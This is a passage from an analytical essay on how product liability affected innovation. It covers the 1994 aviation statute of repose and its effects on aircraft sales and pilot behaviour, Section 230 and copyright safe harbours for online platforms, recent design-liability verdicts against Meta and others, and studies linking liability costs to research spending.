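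The rival explanation doesn't account as well for why sales stayed down. Spending on boats had recovered by 1985, but aircraft shipments kept falling even as fuel and credit became cheaper and the economy grew for most of the decade. The stock of used aircraft must be part of the reason, and so must tax changes. In 1986, businesses lost a valuable tax credit for buying new aircraft, and Works in Progress puts the effect of the tax changes at about 10% of the price. The number of student pilots also fell by more than a third between 1980 and 1994, though expensive aircraft may have been one cause.

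Some people still wanted new aircraft. From 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more new kit aircraft than new factory-built single-engine ones. The buyer assembles a kit at home and counts as its builder, so the company that sold the parts is much harder to sue. Kits also cost less because their owners do the work. Their popularity therefore suggests that price was a bigger obstacle than lack of interest, but it doesn't prove that lawsuits had ruined the market for ordinary aircraft.

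The most likely explanation is that overproduction, fuel prices and high interest rates started the collapse, and lawsuits then made it deeper and longer. Tarry and Truitt reach roughly the same conclusion. The timing makes it hard to accept Nelson and Drews's stronger claim that rising liability costs reduced sales by 90%, which is nearly the whole collapse.

The researchers estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised its accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000, and that high prices pushed buyers towards homebuilt aircraft, which crash more often. If lawsuits caused even a third of the fall in sales, they made flying more dangerous by leaving more people in older or homebuilt aircraft, whatever their effect on the design of new ones.

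### The 1994 Act

The Senate passed the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* by 91 votes to 8. The Act, a statute of repose, ends a manufacturer's liability for accidents more than 18 years after the aircraft is delivered to its first buyer or to a dealer. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not flying a scheduled passenger service, and it overrides any state law that would allow a later suit. A replacement part has its own 18-year period, which starts when its installation is complete. The Act has four exceptions. The table shows how these rules apply to the crash of a 20-year-old aircraft.

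| Claim | Can the victim sue the manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| A pilot blames the original wing | No |
| A pilot blames a five-year-old replacement fuel pump | Yes, the maker of the pump |
| The aircraft hits somebody on the ground | Yes, because the victim was not aboard |
| The victim was a patient on an air ambulance | Yes |
| The manufacturer knowingly hid required safety information from the federal regulator, and this led to the harm | Yes, but the victim has to prove it |
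| The manufacturer gave a written warranty that still applies | Yes |

The exceptions mostly protect people who never chose to fly in an old aircraft. They do not cover an ordinary passenger who accepts a lift from a friend, although passengers rarely know how old an aircraft is and have little control over how it is flown. Such a passenger can still sue the pilot, the owner or a careless mechanic, but can collect damages only if one of them has money.

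Joseph Beyer's Bonanza was 23 years old when it crashed, so under the Act his family could have sued over the original tail only by proving that Beech had concealed something from the regulator. That might have been difficult, because government investigators had been writing to their superiors about the tail since 1956. Statutes of repose are based on the assumption that serious defects show up early. The V-tail's defect did, but Beech resisted fixing it for longer than the Act would have allowed suits.

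The Act did not apply to suits already in progress. In 2001 a jury awarded $480 million against Cessna over the 1989 crash of a 1965 aircraft. Works in Progress takes this as a sign that liability still troubled the industry, but a suit over a 1989 crash would normally have begun before the Act passed, so the award is weak evidence of how well the Act worked.

The Act saved manufacturers fairly little on each new aircraft. At a rough estimate of $1,000 a year, cutting 30 years of liability to 18 saves about $12,000, none of it until the aircraft is 18 years old. The relief from liability for existing aircraft was much larger, because about 70% of the fleet was already over 18 when the Act passed. In theory, that should have improved the companies' finances and their chances of getting insurance more than it lowered their prices.

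### A partial recovery

According to GAO, the average price of a new piston aircraft rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, an increase of 25% after inflation. Manufacturers said they were selling more advanced aircraft than before.

Other evidence favored the Act's supporters. One large manufacturer told GAO that it had about 80 open lawsuits, down from around 900 in the early 1980s. Cessna's chief lawyer estimated in 1997 that new suits were arriving at less than half the rate of the five years before the Act. Cessna reopened its production lines for piston-engine aircraft in 1996 and had shipped about 3,000 aircraft by the time of GAO's report. The manufacturers' trade association, GAMA, claimed more than 25,000 new jobs and a rise of over 150% in research spending.

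GAO asked six experts to explain the recovery in manufacturing, and they rated the Act as the most important cause. One expert came from GAMA and another from AOPA, which had both wanted the Act, so those two experts' ratings shouldn't count for much. The experts also gave weight to the strong economy of the late 1990s and to fractional ownership, in which several people or companies each buy a share in a business jet. Government also helped in other ways. NASA was paying for research into better small aircraft, and Tarry and Truitt note that state and local governments had offered Cessna free land, tax relief, $20 million in cash and subsidised training.

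Comparing types of aircraft is a crude way to separate these causes. Shipments of piston aircraft nearly quadrupled between 1994 and 2000, while shipments of jets and turboprops, calculated by subtracting piston aircraft from the total, about doubled. The Act also covered small jets, but the old aircraft behind most of the lawsuits were nearly all piston models. If the boom would have doubled piston sales anyway, the Act and Cessna's subsidies could account for the rest of the increase. Cessna's return was probably the Act's clearest effect, since Meyer had said beforehand that the company would resume production if the law changed.

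But shipments in 2000 were still less than a sixth of their 1978 level, and they have hardly grown since. AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025* reports deliveries of 3,230 aeroplanes that year, including 1,782 with piston engines and 854 business jets. These figures include aircraft built outside the United States, so the American total is lower. In 1978, American companies alone built more than 14,000 single-engine aircraft.

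If lawsuits had caused most of the collapse, limiting them should have revived more of the market than it did. That argument needs some caution, because the Act left manufacturers fully liable for an aircraft's first 18 years, and an industry that has lost 95% of its sales also loses dealers, flight schools and future customers. The number of active private pilots fell by another 13% in the four years after the Act. An aircraft also costs more to build when a factory makes a few hundred a year instead of several thousand. Still, high prices and weak demand have persisted for three decades since the Act, which fits the view that lawsuits were only one of several problems.

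The companies that survived did so largely by selling to richer customers. Tarry and Truitt found that manufacturers' total revenue rose even as they sold fewer aircraft, because they had moved into business jets and turboprops. These had higher profit margins and were flown by professional pilots, who crashed less often. GAMA (2026) valued the 2025 deliveries at $35.7 billion. The industry is large and profitable, but cheap aeroplanes for private pilots nearly disappeared. They had the thinnest margins, so under the economic model liability should have hurt them most.

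### Pilots who could no longer sue

The Act also let economists test whether the right to sue makes people less careful. Both pilots and manufacturers can help prevent harm from crashes. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) studies what happened when pilots lost the right to sue. An earlier version of the paper (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) sets out the model and data.

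Let e be what the pilot spends on care, q what the manufacturer spends, and p(e, q) the chance of a crash that does harm H. If the manufacturer has to pay a share s of the harm, the two sides try to minimise different sums:

pilot: e + (1 − s) · p(e, q)H

manufacturer: q + s · p(e, q)H

Ideally, the manufacturer and the pilot would both act to minimise the total cost of precautions and expected harm, e + q + p(e, q)H. No value of s leads both of them to do so. Suppose a crash costs $1 million and the manufacturer would pay 60% of it. An inspection that costs the pilot $600 and cuts the chance of a crash by 1 in 1,000 is worth doing, because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm. But the pilot bears only 40% of that harm, so the inspection saves the pilot $400, and the pilot skips it. If the manufacturer pays nothing, the pilot has the inspection done, but liability then gives the manufacturer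 no reason to take precautions.

A change in liability therefore usually pushes manufacturers and the pilots or owners in opposite directions, and accident figures show only the combined result. The Act avoided most of this problem because manufacturers settle an aircraft's design long before it turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from what the pilot or owner does.

The economists matched the federal register of more than 210,000 aircraft to accident records from 1982 to 2003. For the 2008 version, they randomly sampled 20,000 aircraft, half of them from those that had crashed at least once, and weighted the sample so that crashes counted in their true proportion. This gave 367,176 observations, each for one aircraft in one year. They compared aircraft over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after 1994, controlling for model, calendar year, year of manufacture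 and the gradual effect of age.

In the published version, losing the right to sue the manufacturer reduced an aircraft's chance of an accident by about 13.6%. The 2008 version estimated a fall of about 11%, and several of its checks support the general result. The chance of an accident fell by about as much for aircraft that turned 18 in the years after the Act as for those already over 18 when it passed. When the economists repeated the analysis as if the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. Comparing only 17- and 19-year-old aircraft gave a fall of about 15%, but there were too few accidents to rule out chance.

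Pilots and owners also changed their behavior. They retired old aircraft sooner, flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. These habits are hard to measure because accident records describe only pilots who crashed, and careful pilots crash less. The economists therefore looked separately at crashes that investigators blamed on the weather alone, which should affect careful and careless pilots about equally. In the 2008 version of the paper, pilots in these crashes had taken about 10% more of the recorded precautions once they could no longer sue.

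The result measures accidents per aircraft per year, so part of the fall comes from people flying less or at safer times, not from greater skill or attention. Tabarrok writes on Marginal Revolution that modest changes in the amount and type of flying were largely responsible. Safer flying is a benefit, but people also gave up flights they wanted to take.

Pilots already have a strong reason to avoid crashes that could kill them, so losing the right to sue the manufacturer might be expected to reduce only minor accidents. In the 2008 version, the fall did come entirely from minor accidents, but the estimated fall in those was close to 100%, which the economists themselves thought too large to believe. In the published version, major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure fell too. The split between minor and major accidents is clearly less reliable than the overall fall. Serious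 accidents may have fallen because injured passengers who can't sue the manufacturer have more reason to sue the pilot or owner, who then has more to lose.

The economists also point out that pilots' associations lobbied hard for the Act, although their members were giving up the right to sue. They take this as a sign that the old system was bad even for the people it compensated. The lobbying is good evidence about pilots, who wanted to be able to buy new aircraft, but passengers had no similar lobby.

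### What the study leaves open about manufacturers

To isolate the behavior of pilots, the study holds design fixed by using aircraft built before the law changed. It therefore can't show whether manufacturers take less care with new aircraft now that their liability ends after 18 years. A company might save money on a part that is likely to fail in year 25. This loss of incentive is probably small, since few companies worry much about costs that far ahead and the regulator has to approve the design.

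Manufacturers can also make old aircraft safer by warning owners or designing a repair, as Beech eventually did for the V-tail. If they did less of this after 1994, any extra accidents would have offset some of the improvement by pilots in the study's results. Accidents still fell, so any harm up to 2003 can't have outweighed the benefit, but a neglected defect might take decades to cause many crashes.

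Evidence from inside the industry suggests that lawsuits had been a clumsy way to improve designs. Peterman (1994), in *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment*, reports that from 1982 to 1992, one company's litigation costs for a line of engines averaged 51% of what it spent on engineering them. Another company moved its landing gear and flap controls to match a federal recommendation, then faced a claim that the new position had confused a pilot. At least one manufacturer removed its manuals' advice on how to get out of cloud safely, because lawyers had argued that it encouraged untrained pilots to fly into cloud.

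Peterman concedes that lawsuits made engineers pay more attention to how parts fail and how well people survive a crash, but concludes that litigation produced little if any of the improvement in safety. Peterman, an engineer who wanted the law changed, chose these examples, and the company with the 51% figure is anonymous. The examples are more convincing about wasted effort than about safety, and the V-tail is a fairly strong counterexample to the claim that litigation did little for safety.

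Cirrus, a newcomer, introduced the best-known safety feature of the recovery when it began delivering its SR20 in 1999 with a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground. Cirrus had no large fleet of old factory-built aircraft, so the Act had removed almost no liability for past sales. Until 2017, injured people could sue over every SR20 in service. Full liability for new aircraft did not stop Cirrus from trying an unfamiliar design.

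## Online platforms: growth under immunity

Carmakers and aircraft makers faced lawsuits over injuries while their industries were still growing, but since 1996 Section 230 has barred most suits against American online platforms, such as Facebook and YouTube, over what their users post. Several companies that grew under this protection are now among the most valuable in the world. Copyright law offers a partial test of whether they needed it, because Section 230 never covered copyright claims.

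### The penalty for moderating

Under American defamation law, a newspaper is liable for a libel much as the writer is, because it chooses what it prints. A newsstand or library is a distributor, and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. In the early 1990s, it was unclear which rule applied to online services.

CompuServe, one of the first such services, won the first important case, *Cubby v. CompuServe*, in 1991. One of its forums carried Rumorville, a newsletter that an outside company wrote and uploaded. The developers of a rival newsletter sued CompuServe over remarks about them in Rumorville. A federal judge in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor. Nobody at CompuServe had read the newsletter before it went out, so CompuServe did not know about the remarks and was not liable.

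Prodigy, a competitor, sold itself as a family service. It had rules for its bulletin boards, software that screened for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete messages. An anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. A New York trial court ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it had advertised its editorial control, according to the law review article *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014).

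Suppose the users of a service post ten libels a year, each of which would do $50,000 of harm if read. Under the two rulings, the service owes nothing if it has no moderators. If it employs moderators who catch nine of the libels before anyone reads them, it owes $50,000 for the one they missed, even though they prevented $450,000 of harm. The rulings therefore penalized moderation that a negligence rule would reward.

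The court in the Prodigy case expected the market to compensate a service for the extra risk. Chander doubts this because checking the factual claims in thousands of posts would cost far more than screening for rude words. Prodigy was already receiving about 60,000 messages a day.

Still, the ruling came from one trial court and did not bind judges elsewhere. Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit that October in return for an apology. Its founder and its president later pleaded guilty to fraud, so the post may well have been true.

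### What Section 230 covers

Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in February 1996 with Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. A separate clause protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. Services were no longer penalized for moderating, but they did not have to moderate to get the immunity.

Section 230 did not mention distributors, which left open whether a service was liable once it knew about a libel. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) settled the question. After the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in 1995, somebody used AOL to advertise T-shirts that joked about the attack, and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. At the worst point he received an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but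 others followed. Zeran argued that AOL was liable as a distributor because it now knew about the problem. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 protected distributors too.

The court reasonably feared that services would otherwise delete anything that drew a complaint. A post might earn a service a fraction of a cent in advertising, while a lawyer would charge hundreds of dollars to work out whether it was libellous. In the economic model's terms, the service collects hardly any of a post's value but would have to pay for all of its harm, so it would remove true and useful posts as well. The ruling hurt people like Zeran, who could sue only an anonymous stranger.

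Other courts followed *Zeran* and applied the immunity to much more than libel. In one case, a 13-year-old girl joined the social network MySpace by claiming to be 18, and a 19-year-old man she met there later assaulted her. Her family said MySpace should have checked her age, but an appeals court dismissed the suit in 2008. Print publishers had no such protection. Chander cites a comparison with the magazine *Soldier of Fortune*, which had to pay millions of dollars over an advertisement that led to a contract killing. An online newspaper carrying the same advertisement would probably have owed nothing.

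The immunity was never complete. Chander notes that it failed as a defence about a third of the time, and that even a successful defence was expensive and often took a year. The table shows roughly the legal position of an American service today.

| Complaint | Is the service protected? |
|---|---|
| A user defames somebody | Yes, even after a complaint |
| A user uploads a pirated film | Only if the service meets the conditions of a copyright safe harbour |
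| The company wrote the harmful material itself | No |
| The company committed a federal crime | No |
| The company knowingly took part in sex trafficking | No, since 2018 |
| The design of the service caused the harm | Courts disagree, but they increasingly let such suits go ahead |

### Copyright, where platforms could lose

In 1993 a federal court held the operator of a bulletin board liable for *Playboy* photographs that users had uploaded, whether or not he knew about them. Copyright owners can claim damages without proving any loss, usually at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. A site with 10,000 pirated songs might therefore owe from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion.

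Internet companies asked Congress for relief from copyright liability. CompuServe's chief lawyer testified that having to monitor everything on their networks would halt such businesses almost immediately. A recording industry representative replied, "Frankly, we don't see it." The two industries eventually compromised, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave services that host users' material a safe harbour. To keep this protection, a service must remove a work promptly when the owner complains, act on infringement it already knows about, and ban repeat offenders, but it does not have to search for pirated material. It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement it could control.

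Four services show how this worked.

| Service | What it did | Result in court | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Kept a central index of songs on its users' computers | Lost in 2001 | Closed that July and went bankrupt in 2002 |
| Grokster | Gave away file-swapping software that needed no central index | Lost in 2005 | Closed that November |
| Veoh | Hosted videos that users uploaded | Won in 2008 and 2009, and on appeal in 2011 | Went bankrupt in 2010 |
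| YouTube | Hosted videos that users uploaded | Won in 2010, had to fight again after an appeal, and won in 2013 | Became the world's largest video site |

Napster had tens of millions of users within two years of its launch in 1999, most of them copying music without paying. Because its computers directed every search, judges found that it knew about the copying and could have stopped much of it. Grokster tried to avoid the same outcome by running no central index of files, and relied on a 1984 ruling that had protected Sony's video recorder because the machine also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it encourages people to infringe copyright, even if its product has lawful uses. Grokster had courted former Napster users and had not tried to filter out pirated files, and it settled for $50 million.

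Liability ended the file-sharing companies, but people kept getting music online. Apple opened a licensed music shop in 2003, and Spotify launched a licensed streaming service in 2008. It is harder to say whether society lost anything when the file-sharing companies closed. They harmed musicians and record companies, but they also gave listeners something the industry had been slow to sell, and with more time they might have found a lawful business. Chander regards the Grokster ruling as mostly friendly to innovation because it punished companies for encouraging infringement and left the technology largely legal.

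Veoh is the more troubling case, because it obeyed the law. It removed videos when owners complained, and it used software to block copies of films it had already taken down. Universal Music sued it anyway in 2007, and also sued three of its investors. Veoh had raised about $70 million by the time it closed, and its founder blamed the weak economy and the distraction of the legal battles. Veoh won its main case against Universal five months before it went bankrupt, and the appeals court upheld the ruling almost two years after the bankruptcy.

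YouTube operated under the same rules and faced a larger suit, for $1 billion, from the media company Viacom. But Google had bought YouTube for $1.65 billion in 2006 and could pay for seven years of litigation. It had held back an eighth of the purchase price, about $200 million, for a year to cover claims against YouTube. Google also built Content ID, a system that recognises copyrighted material and lets the owner block it or take the advertising money. By 2018 Google had spent more than $100 million on Content ID, which was more than Veoh had raised in total.

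YouTube was also far more popular than Veoh, which might have failed without any lawsuit, and two companies are a small sample. But as with DuPont's implant business, the cost of litigation damaged Veoh even though the courts reached the right result. A safe harbour protects a small company only if it can afford to prove that it qualifies, or if judges dismiss weak claims quickly.

The copyright cases suggest that platforms needed some protection from liability, but not complete immunity. Platforms that carried other people's videos, music and pictures became a huge industry while facing real copyright liability. But they had a safe harbour, and the rule they started from, strict liability for everything users upload, might well have stopped YouTube in its first year.

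### Chander's case, and the test of Europe

Chander argues that American law in the 1990s amounted to an industrial policy for internet companies. Congress and the courts reduced the companies' liability for users' posts, gave them copyright safe harbours and left them almost free to use personal data. European and Asian governments offered less legal protection, which held back competitors there. Google helped fund the research, according to the article.

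The argument depends on how investors see legal risk. A venture capital firm in 2005 might be considering a young company with millions of users and no profit. If a court could hold that company liable for everything its users share, the firm's money might all go to lawyers and claimants. An injunction requiring the company to check every post could be just as bad, because the checking might cost more than the service earns. American law removed much of this risk at the stage when companies most often run out of money.

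Chander supports this with examples from abroad. Until Japan amended its copyright law in 2009, running a search engine on servers there risked breaking that law, so Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside the country. The founder of 2channel, a huge Japanese bulletin board, paid a company in California $20,000 a month to host it, and still faced judgments worth millions of dollars. In 2010 an Italian court convicted Google executives because the company had been slow to remove a video of teenagers bullying a disabled boy. An appeals court overturned the convictions almost three years later.

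Europe is the obvious test because it had a safe harbour too. The European Union's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected hosting services from liability for illegal material if they did not know about it and removed it quickly once they did. It also barred governments from requiring services to monitor everything they carried. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026), in *When Hosting Becomes Doing*, write that the directive aimed to avoid stifling online services and largely succeeded. Yet Europe produced far fewer large platforms. A 2024 report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, found that foreign companies supply more than 80% of Europe's digital products and services, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟法院一纸判决，互联网平台的“免责金牌”碎了* (2026).

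Chander would answer that Europe's safe harbour was weaker. This is true for defamation, because a European service lost its protection once it knew about the libel, but American and European rules on copyright were much alike. Dailymotion, a French video site, opened in 2005, within weeks of YouTube. A Paris court held it liable in 2007 for a film that users had uploaded, and France's highest court ruled in its favour only in 2011. YouTube was also in court during those years. Dailymotion survived but never came close to catching up with YouTube. Its smaller home market and lack of an owner like Google seem at least as important as the law in explaining why.

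Asia provides some evidence against the theory. Cyworld in South Korea and Mixi in Japan became very popular social networks under laws that Chander describes as strict. China makes platforms police their users far more heavily than any Western country, and it produced Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. China also blocked most of their American competitors from its large market, which must have helped.

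Part of Chander's case rests on privacy law rather than on liability for what users post. Facebook's News Feed, which began showing people their friends' activity in 2006 without asking first, might have broken European data law. But a narrow American privacy law did keep a Netflix feature out of the United States. The feature, launched in 2011 in the other 44 countries where Netflix operated, showed Facebook users what their friends were watching. The American law, passed in 1988, set damages of $2,500 for each unauthorised disclosure of a person's video rentals. One violation for each of Netflix's 20 million American subscribers would have cost $50 billion, more than the company was worth. Netflix grew anyway, and Congress relaxed the law in 2013.

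The immunity probably helped American platforms, especially small ones with many users and little money. But the United States also had more venture capital, a large market with one main language, and a head start. Techdirt's *The EU Wants To Grow Homegrown Tech* (2026) blames Europe's lack of platforms mostly on Europe itself, including its courts. Nobody has separated the effect of liability law from these other advantages, and comparing a few countries cannot do so.

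### What services did when Congress made an exception

In 2018 Congress removed part of the immunity, which gives a rare chance to see how services respond. The law, known as FOSTA, let victims of sex trafficking sue websites that had knowingly taken part in the trafficking. It also made running a website with intent to promote prostitution a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements, closed its personal advertisements in the United States within two days of the Senate's vote, before the president had signed the bill. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums, and some small dating sites closed. Federal agents seized Backpage, the site that Congress had mainly wanted to stop, under older laws five days before the signing.

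The services removed much lawful content. Most people who used Craigslist's personals were looking for a date, but the company had no cheap way to tell them from traffickers. The advertisements were also free, so they earned nothing to pay for even one lawsuit. Closing the personals is what the economic model predicts for a product with a very thin margin. Paid dating apps had revenue to protect and mostly stayed open.

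Courts later read the exception narrowly. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that victims could sue only if the website's own conduct amounted to trafficking. Congress's audit office had found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new offence just once and that no victim had yet won damages under the law. It also found that part of the online sex trade had moved to sites abroad, where American police had more trouble getting evidence. Craigslist had given up a whole category of service because of a law that was then rarely used. The loss might have been smaller if Congress had defined the forbidden conduct more clearly.

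### Liability returns through design

Lawyers found a broader way around Section 230 by suing over how a company had built its product rather than what users had posted. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter shortly before. Two of the families claimed that Snapchat's maker, Snap, had encouraged reckless driving, because many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour.

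In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the parents' suit proceed because it treated Snap as a manufacturer rather than a publisher. Their complaint did not depend on any picture a user had posted. It concerned a choice the company had made for every user, as a claim against a carmaker over a dangerous dashboard would. Snap removed the speed filter the next month.

A similar suit helped to close Omegle, a service that paired strangers at random for video chats. Omegle had paired an 11-year-old girl with a man who went on to abuse her for years. In 2022 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the complaint was about a design that matched children with adults. Omegle shut down in November 2023 as part of a settlement. It had very few staff, and its founder said running it was no longer sustainable. Closing it was the right result if the risk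 to children outweighed the benefit to adults.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so the immunity for other people's information did not cover it. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision from the previous month, in which platforms had benefited from the argument that choosing what to show is expression. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in 2025, in a case about Facebook's algorithm, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

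The first large trials came in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube had negligently harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay to avoid the platforms' immunity for users' posts. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

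New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law. The attorney general's office had created a profile for an imaginary 13-year-old girl, which soon attracted sexual material and approaches from predators. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding the harm its apps caused, and in August a judge added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge compared Meta's platforms to factories. The money does not go to individual victims because the state brought the case under its consumer protection law.

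The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) says that $420 million of the $567 million fund is for treatment. Meta must also try to build a better system for identifying users under 13, within two years, and make it easier to report them. The judge did not order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly because of Section 230, so the law still limits what a court can order even when a platform loses. Meta said it would appeal.

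These sums are small for Meta. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes internal documents in which the company projected that about $16 billion, or 10% of its annual revenue, came from advertisements for scams and illegal goods. This implies total revenue of about $160 billion a year. At that rate, Meta takes in the whole Los Angeles award in about 20 minutes and the two New Mexico payments, $942 million together, in about two days.

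Future cases could cost far more. If every state won as much per resident as New Mexico, which has about 2.1 million people, Meta would owe about $150 billion, nearly a full year's revenue. Thousands of individual suits are also pending, and 3,000 awards the size of the one in Los Angeles would total $18 billion. Most plaintiffs will probably get much less, and appeals may overturn the verdicts so far. But the possible total is large enough to affect how Meta designs its products. In 2024, with many of these suits already under way, Instagram made teenagers' accounts private by default and restricted who could message them. State laws and hostile hearings in Congress were also pushing Meta toward such changes, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

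Smaller companies can afford less liability. Snap lost about $700 million in 2024, so a bill that Meta could pay from a few days' revenue would be a serious problem for Snap.

### Europe narrows its safe harbour

European courts have also started to treat recommendation as something a platform does itself. Coyote, a French driving app that lets users warn each other about hazards, challenged a French rule against passing on the location of certain police checks. In June 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that a service controls information if it uses an algorithm to decide how and in what order people see it. Such a service therefore loses the hosting exemption, according to the court's summary of the case, *Information society services* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

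Nearly every large platform ranks posts this way. FitzGerald (2026) writes in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* that the ruling, taken at face value, "eviscerates" Europe's equivalent of Section 230. The effect may be smaller, because merely categorising or indexing posts does not count as control, according to De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, a law firm's summary. Baneke and colleagues also explain that a service that loses the exemption is liable only if someone shows that it broke a national or European law.

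The case concerned the directive of 2000, which the EU has since replaced with the Digital Services Act. Baneke and colleagues think the ruling matters for the new law too, because its liability rules are nearly the same. In September a German court held Meta liable under the new law for fraudulent advertisements that used a businessperson's picture and company logo without permission. The court based its decision on how Meta's advertising algorithms work. In *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, Johnson (2026) objects that this sets an unrealistic standard and that governments should pursue the fraudsters instead. The objection is fair for ordinary posts but weaker for advertisements, because the platform is paid for them. Meta's internal systems flagged many suspect advertisements, but Meta removed one only if the systems estimated at least a 95% chance of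 fraud. A company that had to pay the victims would probably choose a lower threshold.

### What growth under immunity can prove

Every American platform grew up while the law protected it from most suits, so the platforms' success cannot show whether a young industry would survive liability. The recent verdicts cannot show this either, because they were against companies that were already enormous, much as design suits reached carmakers only after three rich firms dominated the industry. Copyright comes closest to a real test, and it shows that a young industry can survive conditional liability, though the liability harms some smaller companies.

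The platforms' harms are similarly hard to attribute to Section 230, because platforms also lacked a safety regulator of the kind that cars and aircraft had. Much of what people dislike online, such as false claims about vaccines or videos that glamorise extreme dieting, is legal to publish, so most of its victims would have had nobody to sue even without Section 230. The immunity mattered more for libel, harassment and dangerous design, where the law would otherwise have offered a claim.

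The history does support a warning about timing. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued to a Senate committee on 18 March 2026 that giving a young industry broad immunity is a mistake that becomes almost impossible to correct (Carson 2026, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*). He said that courts stop hearing the cases from which they would have worked out sensible rules, the industry becomes rich enough to defend its protection, and legislators cannot agree on a replacement. According to *Learning From Section 230*, a republished version of the testimony, 16% of Americans were online when Congress passed Section 230, and Google did not exist.

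Carson told the senators that some critics blame Congress for the immunity and others blame the *Zeran* ruling for broadening it. The first group argues that Congress needed only the clause protecting good-faith moderation, which dealt with the Prodigy decision, and should have let courts decide case by case when a service is liable for users' posts. This is plausible, since courts could have built on existing rules for publishers and distributors. But they might have taken years, and a company in Veoh's position could have gone bankrupt in the meantime.

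In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) reaches a related conclusion from the opposite political direction. Dickinson opposes most new regulation of technology and thinks that general rules about harm, fraud and contracts handle inventions better than special statutes, which tend to become outdated and favour established companies. The same reasoning counts against a special immunity, because it is also a statute for one technology.

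Carson overstates how fixed the law is. One week after the testimony, the Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube, which it could do because judges had allowed claims about design without any action by Congress. But *Lemmon* came 25 years after Section 230 passed, and in that time Congress made only one significant exception. The airlines' liability cap lasted even longer, about 70 years.

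## Investment, patents and product withdrawals after liability changed

Technology, regulation and the economy all changed along with the law, so the histories of cars, aircraft and platforms seldom isolate the effect of liability. Economists have come closer to isolating it by comparing firms, states or products that faced different amounts of liability at the same time. Their results don't show that liability generally stops innovation. Moderate liability usually went with more research, probably because companies were working on safety. The clearest losses came when companies stopped selling products that earned little compared with the cost of defending them in court.

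### Research spending across industries

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore made the first large comparison of firms' liability costs and research spending in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). They studied large American manufacturers in many industries between 1980 and 1984, estimating each firm's expected liability costs from its insurance premiums and measuring its research spending as a share of sales. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending by 15%. At very high levels, it reduced research spending.

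The turning point is easy to misread. A simple curve of this shape is

R = R<sub>0</sub> + aL − bL²

where R is research and L is liability costs, both as a percentage of sales, and R<sub>0</sub> is what the firm would spend on research with no liability. Research peaks where L equals a/2b. Suppose R<sub>0</sub> is 2, a is 1 and b is 0.25. Research then peaks at 3% of sales when liability costs 2% of sales, and falls back to 2% when liability costs 4%. Between those two points, more liability means less research, but the firm still does more than it would under complete immunity.

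According to Geistfeld's survey *Products Liability* (1997), ten industry groups were at or near the real turning point in the mid-1980s. On a curve like this one, further increases in liability would have reduced their research, but lawsuits had not necessarily pushed it below its level without any liability.

The comparison can't show whether liability costs led firms to do more research or research raised their liability costs. New products can increase the risk that insurers cover, and Viscusi and Moore found that firms with new products paid more for liability insurance. Liability was more closely linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes, which is some evidence that companies were redesigning products to avoid suits over defective designs. But new products also attract suits, so research could also have raised liability costs.

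In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) took a gloomier view of the same results. He concluded that product liability "often serves as a barrier to innovations that would reduce accidents", while accepting that cause and effect were hard to separate. This conclusion relies heavily on the firms with the highest liability costs, and the 1993 estimate for the average firm suggests the opposite. His argument that more new products are not always a gain is more convincing, because buyers may not value the extra safety as much as it costs.

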